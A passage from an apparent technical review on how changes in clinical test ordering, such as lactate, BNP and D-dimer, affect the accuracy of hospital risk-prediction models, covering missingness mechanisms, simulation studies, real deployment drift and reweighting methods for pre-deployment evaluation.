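Adding the test result to the model does not solve the problem. Suppose lactate is high in 70% of ill patients and 10% of well ones, whether or not they are tested. Under the original practice, 560 ill and 180 well patients have a high result, so the model predicts a risk of 76% for patients with that result. With broad testing, 665 ill and 810 well patients have a high result, and the true risk is 45%. For a normal result, the model still predicts 12.9%, although the true risk has fallen to 3.8%. The man with the hernia would have had an estimate of 2.7% under the original practice, when he would not have been tested. Now that he is tested and his lactate is normal, his estimate is 12.9%.

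### Missing at random and not at random

Whether a prediction stays accurate after a change in test ordering depends largely on what determines the orders. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) briefly states the standard classification statisticians use for this.

- Values are missing completely at random if the chance of being missing depends on neither observed nor unobserved data. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* gives the example of a technician who forgets to record a result, for reasons unconnected with the patient.
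- They are missing at random if that chance depends only on observed data. An example is a protocol under which nurses send a lactate for every patient with a recorded temperature above 38.3 °C, and for nobody else.
- They are missing not at random if the chance depends on unobserved data. A doctor who orders a lactate because the patient's skin is mottled, and does not record the mottling, produces missing values of this kind.

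"Missing at random" means that once the temperature is known, the absence of a lactate result gives no further information about what the result would have been. The name is misleading because the temperature protocol involves no randomness.

Missing values of the first two kinds are called ignorable. Many imputation studies have concentrated on the easiest case, values missing completely at random, which is also the least realistic. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* cites a review of 46 such studies of health records, in which this was the mechanism simulated most often (63%).

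### When the best possible predictor stays the same

Suppose instead that doctors at the same hospital decide whom to test by temperature alone, and that nurses record every patient's temperature. Of the 10,000 patients, 2,000 have a fever, and 600 of those are ill. Of the 8,000 patients without a fever, 400 are ill. At first, the doctors test 80% of the patients with a fever and 10% of the others. After the change in practice, they test 95% and 90%. The table gives the number of ill patients in each group.

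| | Tested, original practice | Untested, original practice | Tested, broad testing | Untested, broad testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 480 of 1,600 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 570 of 1,900 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| No fever | 40 of 800 (5%) | 360 of 7,200 (5%) | 360 of 7,200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Everyone | 520 of 2,400 (21.7%) | 480 of 7,600 (6.3%) | 930 of 9,100 (10.2%) | 70 of 900 (7.8%) |

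Whether the hospital's change in ordering can be ignored depends on the model's inputs. A model that receives the temperature predicts 30% or 5%, and both figures stay correct. A model that receives only the order still predicts 21.7% for tested patients, although their true risk falls to 10.2%.

In *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024) call a shift in missingness ignorable if, in both the source and the target, the chance that a value is missing depends only on observed data. They prove that an ignorable shift does not change the best possible predictor, meaning the rule with the lowest achievable error given the available inputs. If the missingness is not ignorable in the source, the target or both, the best possible predictor will generally change.

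The proof starts from what the best possible predictor does with a patient who lacks some results. It takes the prediction f that it would make with every value known, and averages it over the values that the missing results might have had:

best prediction = ∫ f(observed, missing) × p(missing | observed, pattern) d(missing),

where "pattern" records which values are missing. The patients have not changed, so neither has f. A new ordering practice can affect the prediction only through the weights, which Bayes' rule splits as follows:

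p(missing | observed, pattern) = p(missing | observed) × p(pattern | observed, missing) / p(pattern | observed).

If ordering depends only on observed data, the two probabilities of the pattern are equal and cancel. This leaves p(missing | observed), which depends on the patients and not on the ordering practice, whether old or new.

Zhou and colleagues earlier proved a similar result for models with missingness indicators. Without indicators, the result does not hold even when values are missing completely at random, and the model needs a separate adaptation method.

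Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that a simple method, such as filling in missing values with the average and then fitting a flexible model, will also arrive at the best possible predictor with enough data, and will then be as safe as multiple imputation under an ignorable shift. This contradicts the advice of many statisticians, who recommend multiple imputation because it can recover the relationship that would hold in complete data, and who expect the resulting model to be more robust.

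### Why fitted models can still fail

A change in ordering practice can make a model less accurate even when the best predictor stays the same. Each combination of available tests has its own error rate, and the change alters how many patients have each combination. If a shortage stops most lactate tests at the hospital that orders them based on temperature, predictions for untested patients remain correct on average, but more patients are predicted from temperature alone. The model then separates ill from well patients less clearly and may no longer be good enough to use.

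A real model also only estimates the best possible predictor, and the estimate is likely to be poor where the training data were sparse. Twenty tests can be present or absent in more than a million combinations. Muller, Scornet and Josse (2026), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, found that a few combinations often account for most of the missing data in real datasets, which makes estimation manageable while ordering practice is stable. But a new order set can turn a rare combination into the usual one. If clinicians following the old protocol never measured lactate in patients without a fever, the training data contain no lactate results from such patients, and the theorem does not help a developer interpret new ones.

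The form of the model can also make its predictions worse when ordering changes. Muller and colleagues discuss logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Even if the formula is exactly right for patients with complete data, it is generally not exactly right for patients with a missing value. If missing values are filled in with a constant such as the average, a logistic model does not become the best possible predictor, however much data it is trained on. Its weights are a compromise fitted to the patients in the training data, and they may suit a new mix of tested and untested patients less well. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) makes the related point that a model may rely too little on an input that was often missing in training and is now usually available, or too much on one that has become scarce.

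### What happened in simulated shifts

Rockenschaub and colleagues tested how several methods performed under such shifts. They simulated 100,000 patients with 50 inputs and a continuous outcome, deleted half of the values, and trained each method on the rest. They then tested it on new data with only a quarter of the values missing, or none, which resembles a hospital starting to order more tests. For comparison, they also trained the same methods on data from the new setting.

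When the shift was ignorable, the best possible predictor did equally well with or without it, as the theorem requires, but the fitted models' performance changed. NeuMiss, a neural network that handles missing values without imputing them, repeatedly did worse on complete data than a rule that predicts the average outcome for everyone. Its training data included almost no patients with complete data. NeuMISE, a variant the researchers designed to avoid this fault, stayed closest to the best possible predictor.

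The direction of the shift also mattered. When tested on data with half the values missing, imputation methods did better if they had been trained with a quarter missing than if they had been trained with half missing. The methods trained on fuller records had probably learned the relationships between inputs more accurately.

For non-ignorable shifts, the results depended on how informative the missing values were. In one set of simulations, the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself. The best possible predictor changed, but using the old one increased the error only slightly. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the error hardly increased at all, because missing values could be largely inferred from the other inputs. Imputation with missingness indicators did particularly badly when the correlations were weak.

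The shift reduced accuracy much more when missingness depended on the outcome, as it does in the 10,000-patient example with unrecorded signs. Without a shift, the methods that used the pattern of missing values were more accurate than even the true formula for complete data. After the shift, they often did worse than predicting the average for everyone. Multiple imputation that used the outcome during training was among the least accurate methods before the shift, but it kept its accuracy afterwards.

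The 10,000-patient example shows the same pattern. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well), so lower is better. Under the original practice, the model that uses only the order has a Brier score of 0.075, compared with 0.090 for a model that gives everyone a risk of 10%. With broad testing, the order model's score rises to 0.127.

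None of these experiments involved real test orders. One set used real data on US births from 1995, but the researchers generated the outcome and deleted the values themselves. Imputation with indicators was the least robust method in that set. The ranking of methods might well differ in hospital data, where tests in a panel go missing together and the reasons for ordering vary from patient to patient.

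### Two different predictions for the same patient

Two models can give the same patient different risks and both be right if one uses only the observed values and the other also uses which values are missing. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) calls the first kind of prediction missingness-unconditional and the second missingness-conditional. In its example, doctors want to know whether an emergency patient with a possible brain injury takes anticoagulants, but such an injury may leave him unable to say. If he doesn't answer, the missingness-unconditional prediction is the general risk of brain injury. The missingness-conditional prediction is higher because it takes into account that he did not answer.

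The same distinction applies to the 10,000 patients whose doctors act on unrecorded signs. If all of them had a lactate test, 700 ill and 900 well patients would have a high result, so the risk of illness based on a high result alone would be 43.8%.

| Lactate in the record | Risk from values alone | Risk from values and pattern, original practice | Risk from values and pattern, broad testing |
|---|---|---|---|
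| High | 43.8% | 75.7% | 45.1% |
| Normal | 3.6% | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| None | 10% | 2.7% | 5.3% |

Risks predicted from test values alone are the same under any ordering practice, so Catoire and colleagues regard these predictions as safe from a missingness shift. While practice is stable, though, they are less accurate than predictions that also use the pattern of missing values. Under the original practice, three quarters of the patients with a high lactate are ill, and a prediction of 43.8% seriously understates their risk. Untested patients are assigned 10%, even though their doctors had good reason not to worry. In their simulations, Catoire and colleagues likewise found that using the pattern reduced the error whenever the two predictions differed. They did not test what happens after a shift.

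When missingness adds no information about the outcome beyond the observed values, the two predictions are the same, so there is no need to choose between them. This is true for the hospital that decides whether to order the test based on temperature.

When the two predictions differ, only the one that uses the pattern can always be learned from the records, since every patient has both a set of values and a pattern. To learn a prediction from values alone, a developer must know how the untested patients' results relate to their outcomes. This is possible in the 10,000-patient example because orders depend only on whether the patient is ill. The tested ill patients are therefore typical of all ill patients, and a developer can apply their 70% rate of high results to all 1,000 ill patients. The resulting prediction of 43.8% would be the best possible at a hospital that tested everyone.

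This can fail if doctors order the test because they suspect a high lactate, the situation covered by the proof of Shahin and colleagues.

Multiple imputation can do the same calculation in more complex data, provided it uses the outcome to fill in missing results. But a new patient's outcome is unknown at the time of prediction. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore warn that imputing with the outcome during training but without it during use creates an artificial shift, even at a hospital where nothing has changed.

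Catoire and colleagues also compared the two approaches in 678 patients with high-speed injuries at a Bordeaux hospital, of whom 147 had severe trauma. Separate models for each pattern of missing data had a Brier score of 0.165, compared with 0.228 for multiple imputation without indicators. They take this as a sign that the pattern was informative. The comparison is weak evidence because predicting the average risk of 21.7% for everyone would have scored 0.170. Multiple imputation did worse than that, so it probably had some problem other than losing the pattern.

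The Bordeaux data show how hard it is to guess what a missing value means. The blood oxygen reading was missing for 32.7% of the patients with severe trauma and only 13.7% of the others, perhaps because staff had more urgent things to do or record. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may leave out the reading when a patient looks stable, but on its own that would produce the opposite pattern.

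### Orders prompted by unrecorded signs

*Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* describes tests that nobody ordered as missing at random, provided that the clinician's suspicion is taken into account. This condition is rarely met, because most records have no field for suspicion. Signs such as mottled skin or confusion influence whether a doctor orders a test and are also associated with the outcome. Unless someone records these signs before the model makes its prediction, the decision to order depends on information that the model lacks, and a change in how doctors act on the signs is not ignorable.

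The absence of an order can be just as ambiguous. Clinicians advising the study *Comparing conventional and Bayesian workflows for clinical outcome prediction modelling*, which predicted severe COVID-19, said that a missing test almost always reflects a clinical decision. The patient might have been doing well, or might have been receiving palliative care, in which case further tests would have served no purpose. A model that cannot distinguish these patients learns an average risk for the two groups, and that average would change if the hospital changed how it tests dying patients.

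Delord measured how much unrecorded reasons for ordering a test can affect a prediction, using 11,362 intensive care stays from MIMIC-II, an early version of the MIMIC database. Staff had measured lactate within 24 hours in 50.6% of the stays. In-hospital mortality was 18.4% among tested patients and 10.3% among untested patients. Delord fitted a model to the tested patients using age, sex, type of unit, heart rate, level of consciousness and four routine blood tests, but not lactate. When applied to the untested patients, the model predicted a mortality of 12.3%, compared with the observed 10.3%.

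The recorded inputs therefore explained about three quarters of the difference in mortality. The remaining 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.2) came from something that influenced the decision to test but was not among the inputs. Likely candidates were mechanical ventilation and arterial blood sampling, which were both more common in tested patients even after Delord accounted for the model's inputs. Both were in the database, so a developer could add them to the model and bring it closer to the ignorable case. Some of the link between arterial sampling and lactate testing may arise because many blood gas analysers report lactate automatically.

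If these units began to measure lactate in everyone, the untested patients would gain a result, so the 2.0 points are a rough estimate of how much a model trained on tested patients would overestimate their risk. The actual error could be smaller, because the new lactate results would help the model predict risk. In Delord's simulations, unrecorded reasons for testing produced an error of 5.25 points in a model without the extra test. Giving the model the untested patients' true results reduced the error to 2.79 points. There was almost no error when testing depended only on the model's inputs, however strongly.

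Imputation did not reduce the overestimate, which was again 2.0 points when Delord filled in each untested patient's lactate from tested patients with similar characteristics. The filled-in values introduce the same error into the larger model, where it is harder to see.

If signs that the model leaves out predict who gets the test, as Delord found, the shift is probably not ignorable. Finding no such signs is only weak evidence that the shift is ignorable, because the most important ones may never have been recorded. Recording more of what clinicians suspect could help. The Virginia order screen, for example, asked clinicians to rate the patient's risk, which captures part of their suspicion in a form that a model can use.

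Introducing a prediction model can also change why doctors order a test. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, points out that the meaning of a missing value may change once clinicians know which variables are useful to the model. If a doctor orders a lactate because the model requires it, the order no longer indicates concern about the patient. A model's alarms could also prompt orders. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) examined the timing of lactate orders around alarms from BEACON, an intensive care model that predicts circulatory failure. The timing was consistent with alarms prompting orders, but the same pattern could arise if the patient's worsening condition separately triggered the alarm and led the doctor to order the test.

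## Accuracy in hospitals where ordering changed

When clinicians start ordering a test more or less often, their patients, treatments and record systems are usually changing too. Of the several studies that followed models through such periods, some found large losses of accuracy and others almost none. The change in ordering is seldom the only possible cause of a loss.

### Fewer BNP and D-dimer tests in Toronto

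*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The study used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within the next two weeks. Its 91 inputs included laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data.

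During those years, one hospital cut its use of two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, at different times. BNP is a hormone that the heart releases under strain, and doctors measure it when they suspect heart failure. D-dimer is a fragment left when blood clots dissolve, and a low result helps to rule out a clot in the lungs. Doctors often order both tests for breathless patients. The article gives inconsistent dates for the two changes, so it is unclear which came first.

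Subasri and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on patients like those in its training data with its accuracy on patients from after the change. The table shows the loss of accuracy they reported for each disease group.

| Disease group | Test whose use fell | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | BNP and D-dimer | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| Mental and neurodevelopmental | BNP | −0.23 | −0.19 |
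| Nervous system | BNP | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Cancers and other growths | D-dimer | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Circulatory | D-dimer | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Digestive | D-dimer | −0.16 | −0.21 |

These losses are large compared with the main model's AUROC of 0.82 and AUPRC of 0.43 for respiratory patients across all seven hospitals. One would also expect a loss in respiratory patients if the model had learned from the decision to order BNP or D-dimer, since breathlessness is a common reason for ordering these tests.

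The other rows are harder to explain. The largest fall in AUROC after the BNP change was in patients with diseases of the nervous system, for whom BNP is seldom a central test. Something else may have changed at the hospital, or much of the fall may be due to chance. Some of the groups were probably small, since the comparison data had 30 times as many cancer patients as the data from after the D-dimer change. The margins of error in the article come from training the network five times with different random starting values, so they don't reflect the uncertainty from having few patients.

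The falls in AUPRC need particular caution because AUPRC tends to fall when the outcome becomes rarer. Subasri and colleagues note that some of the shifts they detected coincided with changes in the share of patients who died. In respiratory patients, the fall of 0.12 in AUROC is therefore better evidence of a real loss of accuracy than the fall of 0.26 in AUPRC.

How the developers filled in missing results may also have affected accuracy. They carried each patient's most recent result forward and filled any gaps before the first result with that result. Neither step supplies a value for a patient who never had the test, so the effect of cutting BNP tests would depend on what input the model received for those patients.

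The study also included a change of laboratory method. Two other hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin in February 2015, and the study's shift detector detected no shift. This is weak evidence that the number of tests matters more to a model than the method behind the results. The detector compared the model's predicted risks before and after the switch, so it would miss a change in an input that the model hardly used. The troponin switch also took place at different hospitals from the BNP and D-dimer changes.

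This study did not isolate the effect of changes in ordering. The patients before and after each change were different people, and their treatment may also have differed. A change in coding could not have directly affected the main model's predictions, because diagnosis codes were not among its inputs.

### Transfer and retraining in the Toronto hospitals

Subasri and colleagues also tested whether models worked at other hospitals. Their detector flagged a shift when they moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the other direction. After the move to academic hospitals, AUROC fell by 0.05 and AUPRC by 0.02 in patients aged 65 or older. In younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 but AUPRC fell by 0.26. Ordering may well differ between the two types of hospital, but so do the patients. For example, community hospitals admitted more people from nursing homes.

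Training on all seven hospitals together raised AUROC by 0.04 and AUPRC by 0.06 at both types of hospital. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05 and 0.06, from a model trained only on community hospitals. Fine-tuning, which retrained only the last layer of an existing network on data from the new setting, helped at every hospital except the one that had cut its BNP and D-dimer tests. At that hospital, the best model came from leaving another hospital out of the training data. The more community data the researchers used for fine-tuning, the worse the model did at academic hospitals.

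A simulation of the model's use from March 2019 to August 2020 compared ways of retraining it. Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best schedule allowed an update every 120 days and used the previous 60 days of data. Longer training made the network lose what it had learned from earlier patients.

The updated model also did better than an unchanged one during the pandemic, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The article reports a gain of 0.44 in AUROC, which is probably an error, because it would mean the unchanged model scored at most 0.56. The simulation did not include the BNP and D-dimer changes, so it does not show whether retraining would have reversed the losses in the table.

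### A cancer model when laboratory use fell

In an earlier study, *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined an algorithm that doctors were already using at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. The algorithm used the previous six months of records, including laboratory results, to estimate each outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk was 10% or more, it prompted the doctor to consider a conversation about the patient's wishes for future care. The researchers analysed 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020.

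| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments with no earlier laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Appointments by telemedicine | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Average predicted risk | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Appointments flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Sensitivity | 58.8% | 42.3% |

The sensitivity figures use each patient's first appointment in each period. With a random appointment instead, sensitivity fell from 71.5% to 59.8%, so the size of the drop depends on which appointment is used.

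Patients in the two periods were similar in age, race, other illnesses and overall death rate. From the earlier data, Parikh and colleagues predicted that 81.2% of the later appointments would have laboratory tests beforehand, but only 75.9% did. As far as the records show, similar patients were having fewer tests.

In the later period, the average predicted risk was 14.0% for appointments with earlier tests and 1.5% for those without. This difference normally makes sense, because a cancer patient who has gone six months without a blood test is probably not having intensive treatment. But when patients stayed at home or doctors postponed tests because of the pandemic, some sicker people would have received the same low estimate.

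If the share of appointments without tests had stayed at 17.7%, the average predicted risk in the later period would have been 0.177 × 1.5% + 0.823 × 14.0% = 11.8%, instead of 11.0%. The increase in untested patients therefore accounts for roughly 0.8 of the 2.2 points by which the average fell. The same calculation for telemedicine gives about 0.2 points, since the average risk was 10.3% for telemedicine appointments and 11.2% for visits in person. The two amounts may overlap. Much of the rest could have come from patients who still had some tests but fewer than before, or from diagnoses that went unrecorded because patients had less contact with the clinic.

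The later journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that overall discrimination and calibration did not decline markedly. This is compatible with the loss of sensitivity, because AUROC hardly changes when most predicted risks fall by a similar amount. A drop of about two points would also look small on a calibration plot, but doctors would no longer have received a prompt for patients who had been just above the 10% threshold.

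This study comes closer than the Toronto one to showing how less testing affects a model, because the researchers followed one model at the same clinics and checked whether the patients had changed. But it still does not isolate the effect of ordering, because telemedicine grew at the same time and the researchers had no data on how far each cancer had spread or how well patients could look after themselves. The scores began to return to normal towards the end of 2020, presumably as routine care resumed.

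### A national risk score with fewer true alarms

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called CAN to estimate the risk that a veteran will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The score treats a missing test as information, because "no result" in the past year is one of its categories for albumin and for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for more than 5 million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020.

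Between the first and last of these years, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3% among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores. The researchers estimate that this tenth contained 18,288 more false positives as a result. AUROC remained stable, but calibration was poor among the patients with the highest predicted risks. The distributions of 19 inputs, including albumin, blood urea nitrogen, hospital stays and telehealth visits, had changed markedly. Most of these changes came with the pandemic.

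The rarer outcome, not the laboratory inputs, explains almost all of the fall in positive predictive value. The share of veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the score still flagged a tenth of all veterans. Had sensitivity stayed at 48%, this change alone would have lowered positive predictive value to about 14.4%, close to the 14.3% observed. This helps explain why the decline was no smaller when Kolla and colleagues retrained the score without the inputs that had changed.

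Part of the fall in admissions may reflect a change in care, since many people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. Ordering, other care and the outcome all changed at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects.

### Small losses and faults in data extraction

Some models lost little accuracy during the same period. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained a model at the University of Michigan on admissions from 2013 to 2017 to predict infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, they report that its AUROC was 0.778 in records from 2019–20 and 0.767 when they ran it on live hospital data in 2020–21.

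Two things differed between these tests: the year and the source of the data. The 2019–20 figures came from a research database, which receives records after the hospital's systems have processed and corrected them. The live model had to use whatever was available that day. Ötles and colleagues therefore extracted the 2020–21 patients again from the research database, and the AUROC for those same patients was 0.783. This let them divide the total loss of 0.011 into two parts:

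- change between years: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005, a slight improvement;
- change in data extraction: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016, a loss.

By contrast, calibration worsened mainly because of the difference between the years, which raised the Brier score from 0.163 to 0.186. The live data raised it only slightly more, to 0.189. The total loss in AUROC is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.033 to 0.056.

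The main extraction problem was with the records of earlier medication. Replacing those inputs with the research database's version raised the AUROC by 0.018 in the first half of the live period, while replacing the laboratory inputs lowered it by 0.001. Some of the problems with laboratory data could look like a change in ordering. The flag marking a result as abnormal could arrive up to a day after the result, and a result's name could change when the result led to further testing.

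The small loss of accuracy between years is weak evidence of how well the model would perform if test ordering changed, because its laboratory inputs barely differed between those years. Only 6 of the 508 laboratory inputs differed significantly, compared with 30 of 932 inputs for hospital locations.

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* also found a stable AUROC during the pandemic. From October 2021 to September 2022, it tracked a model that predicts whether a blood culture will be positive. The model's AUROC of 0.78 was within the range of earlier tests, although the hospital's COVID-19 protocols changed monthly and 328 patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. The study does not separate the effects of changes in ordering from the other effects of the pandemic.

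### Sepsis prediction and the switch to new codes

Accuracy fell more in a study that covered a longer period. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), Guo, Pfohl and colleagues trained neural networks on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients, up to 2017–2019. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The models made predictions four hours after admission to intensive care, and their inputs included whether staff had done each laboratory test in various periods before then.

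In 2017–2019, the sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 data had an AUROC 0.090 lower than one trained on 2017–2019 data (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). At a risk threshold of 10%, the older model's sensitivity fell from 65% in the first period to 57% in the last, and its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly did not flag, fell from 72% to 64%. Among 100 patients, of whom 11 would develop sepsis, this meant about one more missed case and seven more false alarms. The performance of the models for death and invasive ventilation changed much less.

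Retraining recovered some of the accuracy. A sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2016 had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 68% in 2017–2019. Across the study's four outcomes, the extra training data raised AUROC by up to 0.049, but some models still did clearly worse than those trained on data from 2017–2019.

Guo and colleagues did not investigate why sepsis prediction declined. More frequent lactate testing may have contributed, since SEP-1 took effect during the study period. The definition of sepsis may also have contributed. The study used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which researchers usually apply to hospital records by looking for antibiotics, cultures and laboratory signs of organ failure. If doctors order more cultures and laboratory tests, the recorded outcome can change along with the model's inputs.

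Coding is a third possibility, because the models also used diagnosis and procedure codes from before the admission to intensive care, and the hospital switched to new disease codes, ICD-10, during the study period. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, show how strongly this switch can affect a model. They predicted death in hospital for 239,246 admissions in MIMIC-IV from diagnosis and procedure codes and patient characteristics such as age, without any laboratory tests.

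The researchers trained a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested each model on every year. Models generally did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the coding change, even though the researchers had merged the old and new codes into broad groups to make them comparable. MIMIC-IV disguises admission dates, so the assigned years could be off by one, but grouping the data into three-year periods led to the same conclusions.

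This result is a warning for interpreting sepsis models from the same hospital, because it shows that a break in accuracy around 2015 can appear in a model that never receives a laboratory result. However, coding probably doesn't fully explain the results of Guo and colleagues, because their model for predicting death also used codes and lost much less accuracy than the sepsis model.

Several causes may have reduced the accuracy of another sepsis model at Beth Israel Deaconess. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (2022) reports that the model's AUROC fell from 0.73 to below 0.60 by the end of 2015, and attributes the drop to the new codes and the hospital's acquisition of several other hospitals. A change in lactate testing under SEP-1 could also have contributed.

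In MIMIC-III, an older version of the database, accuracy at predicting death also fell suddenly when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. *Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites earlier work that reported this drop.

### Attributing a loss to ordering

None of these studies isolates the effect of changes in ordering on accuracy. That would require estimating how accurate the model would have been if ordering had stayed the same while the patients, treatments and records changed as they did.

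A comparison hospital could provide that estimate. In a hypothetical example, a model's AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.74 at a hospital that cuts D-dimer testing, and from 0.82 to 0.80 at a similar hospital nearby that does not. This suggests that 0.02 of the first hospital's loss came from changes that affected both hospitals, such as a bad flu season, and the other 0.06 from something specific to the first, such as the testing cut or a new ward that opened in the same month. If several hospitals cut testing at different times and accuracy fell at each of them soon afterwards, there would be much stronger evidence that the cuts caused the drop. The Toronto data, which cover seven hospitals over a decade, might support at least the two-hospital comparison.

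Comparing different hospitals at a single time, or weekdays with weekends, is weaker because the patients differ as well as the testing.

The effect of a change in ordering also depends on which outcome the model predicts. Deaths are recorded whatever tests doctors order, but recording a case of sepsis or *C. difficile* infection often requires a test. In the Michigan study, patients counted as infected only after a positive stool test, which doctors ordered when they suspected the infection. If doctors had become more willing to test, the recorded outcomes would therefore have changed as well as the model's inputs.

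The increase in lactate testing around SEP-1 could be a good case to study, because Rhee and colleagues found that severity of illness and the death rate hardly changed. The new codes took effect in the same month as SEP-1, but a model that predicts death without using codes would avoid most of that problem. Researchers would still need to account for changes in treatment, since SEP-1 also covers antibiotics and fluids.

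A model's AUROC can stay the same even when a change in ordering has harmed its accuracy, because other changes can offset the harm. Ötles and colleagues found that the changes between 2019–20 and 2020–21 made infections slightly easier to predict. If ordering had reduced accuracy by a similar amount, the two effects would have cancelled out. If retraining restores accuracy, the cause of the loss is still uncertain, because new data can correct for new codes or different patients as well as for new ordering habits.

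The method that worked for data extraction in Michigan is difficult to apply to changes in ordering. Ötles and colleagues could run the same patients through both data sources, but a researcher cannot observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a test order. If a hospital has started testing more people, a researcher can delete some of the new results to imitate the old practice, but must guess whom the doctors would have tested before, and the doctors' reasons may never have been recorded. If the hospital has started testing fewer people, the researcher can only estimate the results of tests that were never done.

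## Testing a model against ordering changes before deployment

Researchers can use a hospital's existing records to estimate roughly how a model would perform under an ordering practice that the hospital has never adopted. Doctors usually leave some ill patients untested and test some well ones, so the records contain tested and untested patients of both kinds. Researchers can give some of these patients more weight and others less until the mix matches the new practice.

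In the example with 10,000 patients whose doctors act on unrecorded signs, the hospital could have done this before adding lactate to its admission order set. The table shows how much each patient would count.

| | Patients in the records | Patients under broad testing | Weight of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, tested | 800 | 950 | 1.19 |
| Ill, untested | 200 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Well, tested | 1,800 | 8,100 | 4.5 |
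| Well, untested | 7,200 | 900 | 0.125 |

The model in that example raises an alert for every tested patient, so it correctly classifies ill patients who had the test and well patients who did not. Its accuracy, the share of patients it classifies correctly, is 80% under the original practice and falls to 18.5% with the weights.

If a model's only input is whether a test was ordered, the researchers can work out how an ordering change affects its error without using weights. Weights are useful for a real model because each patient's record includes a pulse, a temperature and perhaps a lactate result. The researchers run the model on those data and multiply its error for each patient by that patient's weight.

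### What the records must contain

Each tested well patient in the table stands for 4.5 patients. If doctors had tested only 9 of the 9,000 well patients, each of the 9 would stand for 900, and the estimate would depend on the peculiarities of a few people. If doctors had tested none of them, weighting could not make up for the missing results. Similarly, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) notes that reweighting cannot reveal the predictive value of measurements that a fixed protocol never takes. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) adds that estimates may also stay biased when some kinds of patient are present but too rare.

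The patients who would newly get the test must also resemble those who already get it, apart from the characteristics the researchers account for. For example, at the hospital that decides by temperature, about 16% of well patients have a fever, but 60% of the well patients it tests do. Suppose researchers reweighted its records so that 90% of well patients had the test, and accounted only for illness. In the reweighted data, 54% of well patients would have a fever. The researchers would have unintentionally changed the patients as well as the ordering. Accounting for temperature too would solve the problem.

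This condition resembles the one for an ignorable shift but can be easier to meet, because researchers evaluating a model on old records know which patients turned out to be ill and can include that among the characteristics.

### Finding the worst-performing subsample

The calculation so far assumes that the hospital knows what its new ordering practice will be. When the hospital does not know this, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) provides a method that searches the existing records for the ordering practice under which the model would do worst.

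The researcher first divides the variables into three sets. The first, Z, contains what must stay the same, such as demographics and whether the patient had the disease. The second is the test order, O, which may change. The third, V, contains everything else, such as vital signs and test results. The probability of the data is then a product:

P(V, O, Z) = P(V | O, Z) × P(O | Z) × P(Z).

Only the middle term, the ordering practice, changes. Earlier methods let the whole patient population vary. When Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a sepsis model that way, the 60% of patients on whom the model performed worst had a markedly different age distribution from the full sample. When they let only the ordering vary, the age distribution stayed the same.

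The researcher then chooses what share of the patients to keep, here called k (the paper writes it as 1 − α). The method selects the patients on whom the model does worst, under two constraints. It can use only O and Z to select them, and it must keep the same share k of every kind of patient in Z. If 10% of all patients are ill, 10% of the subsample must be ill too. The worst-case risk is the model's average error in that subsample:

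R(k) = max over h of (1 / k) × E[h(O, Z) × μ(O, Z)], where E[h(O, Z) | Z] = k.

Here μ(O, Z) is the model's expected error for patients with order status O and characteristics Z, and h(O, Z) is the fraction of those patients included in the subsample.

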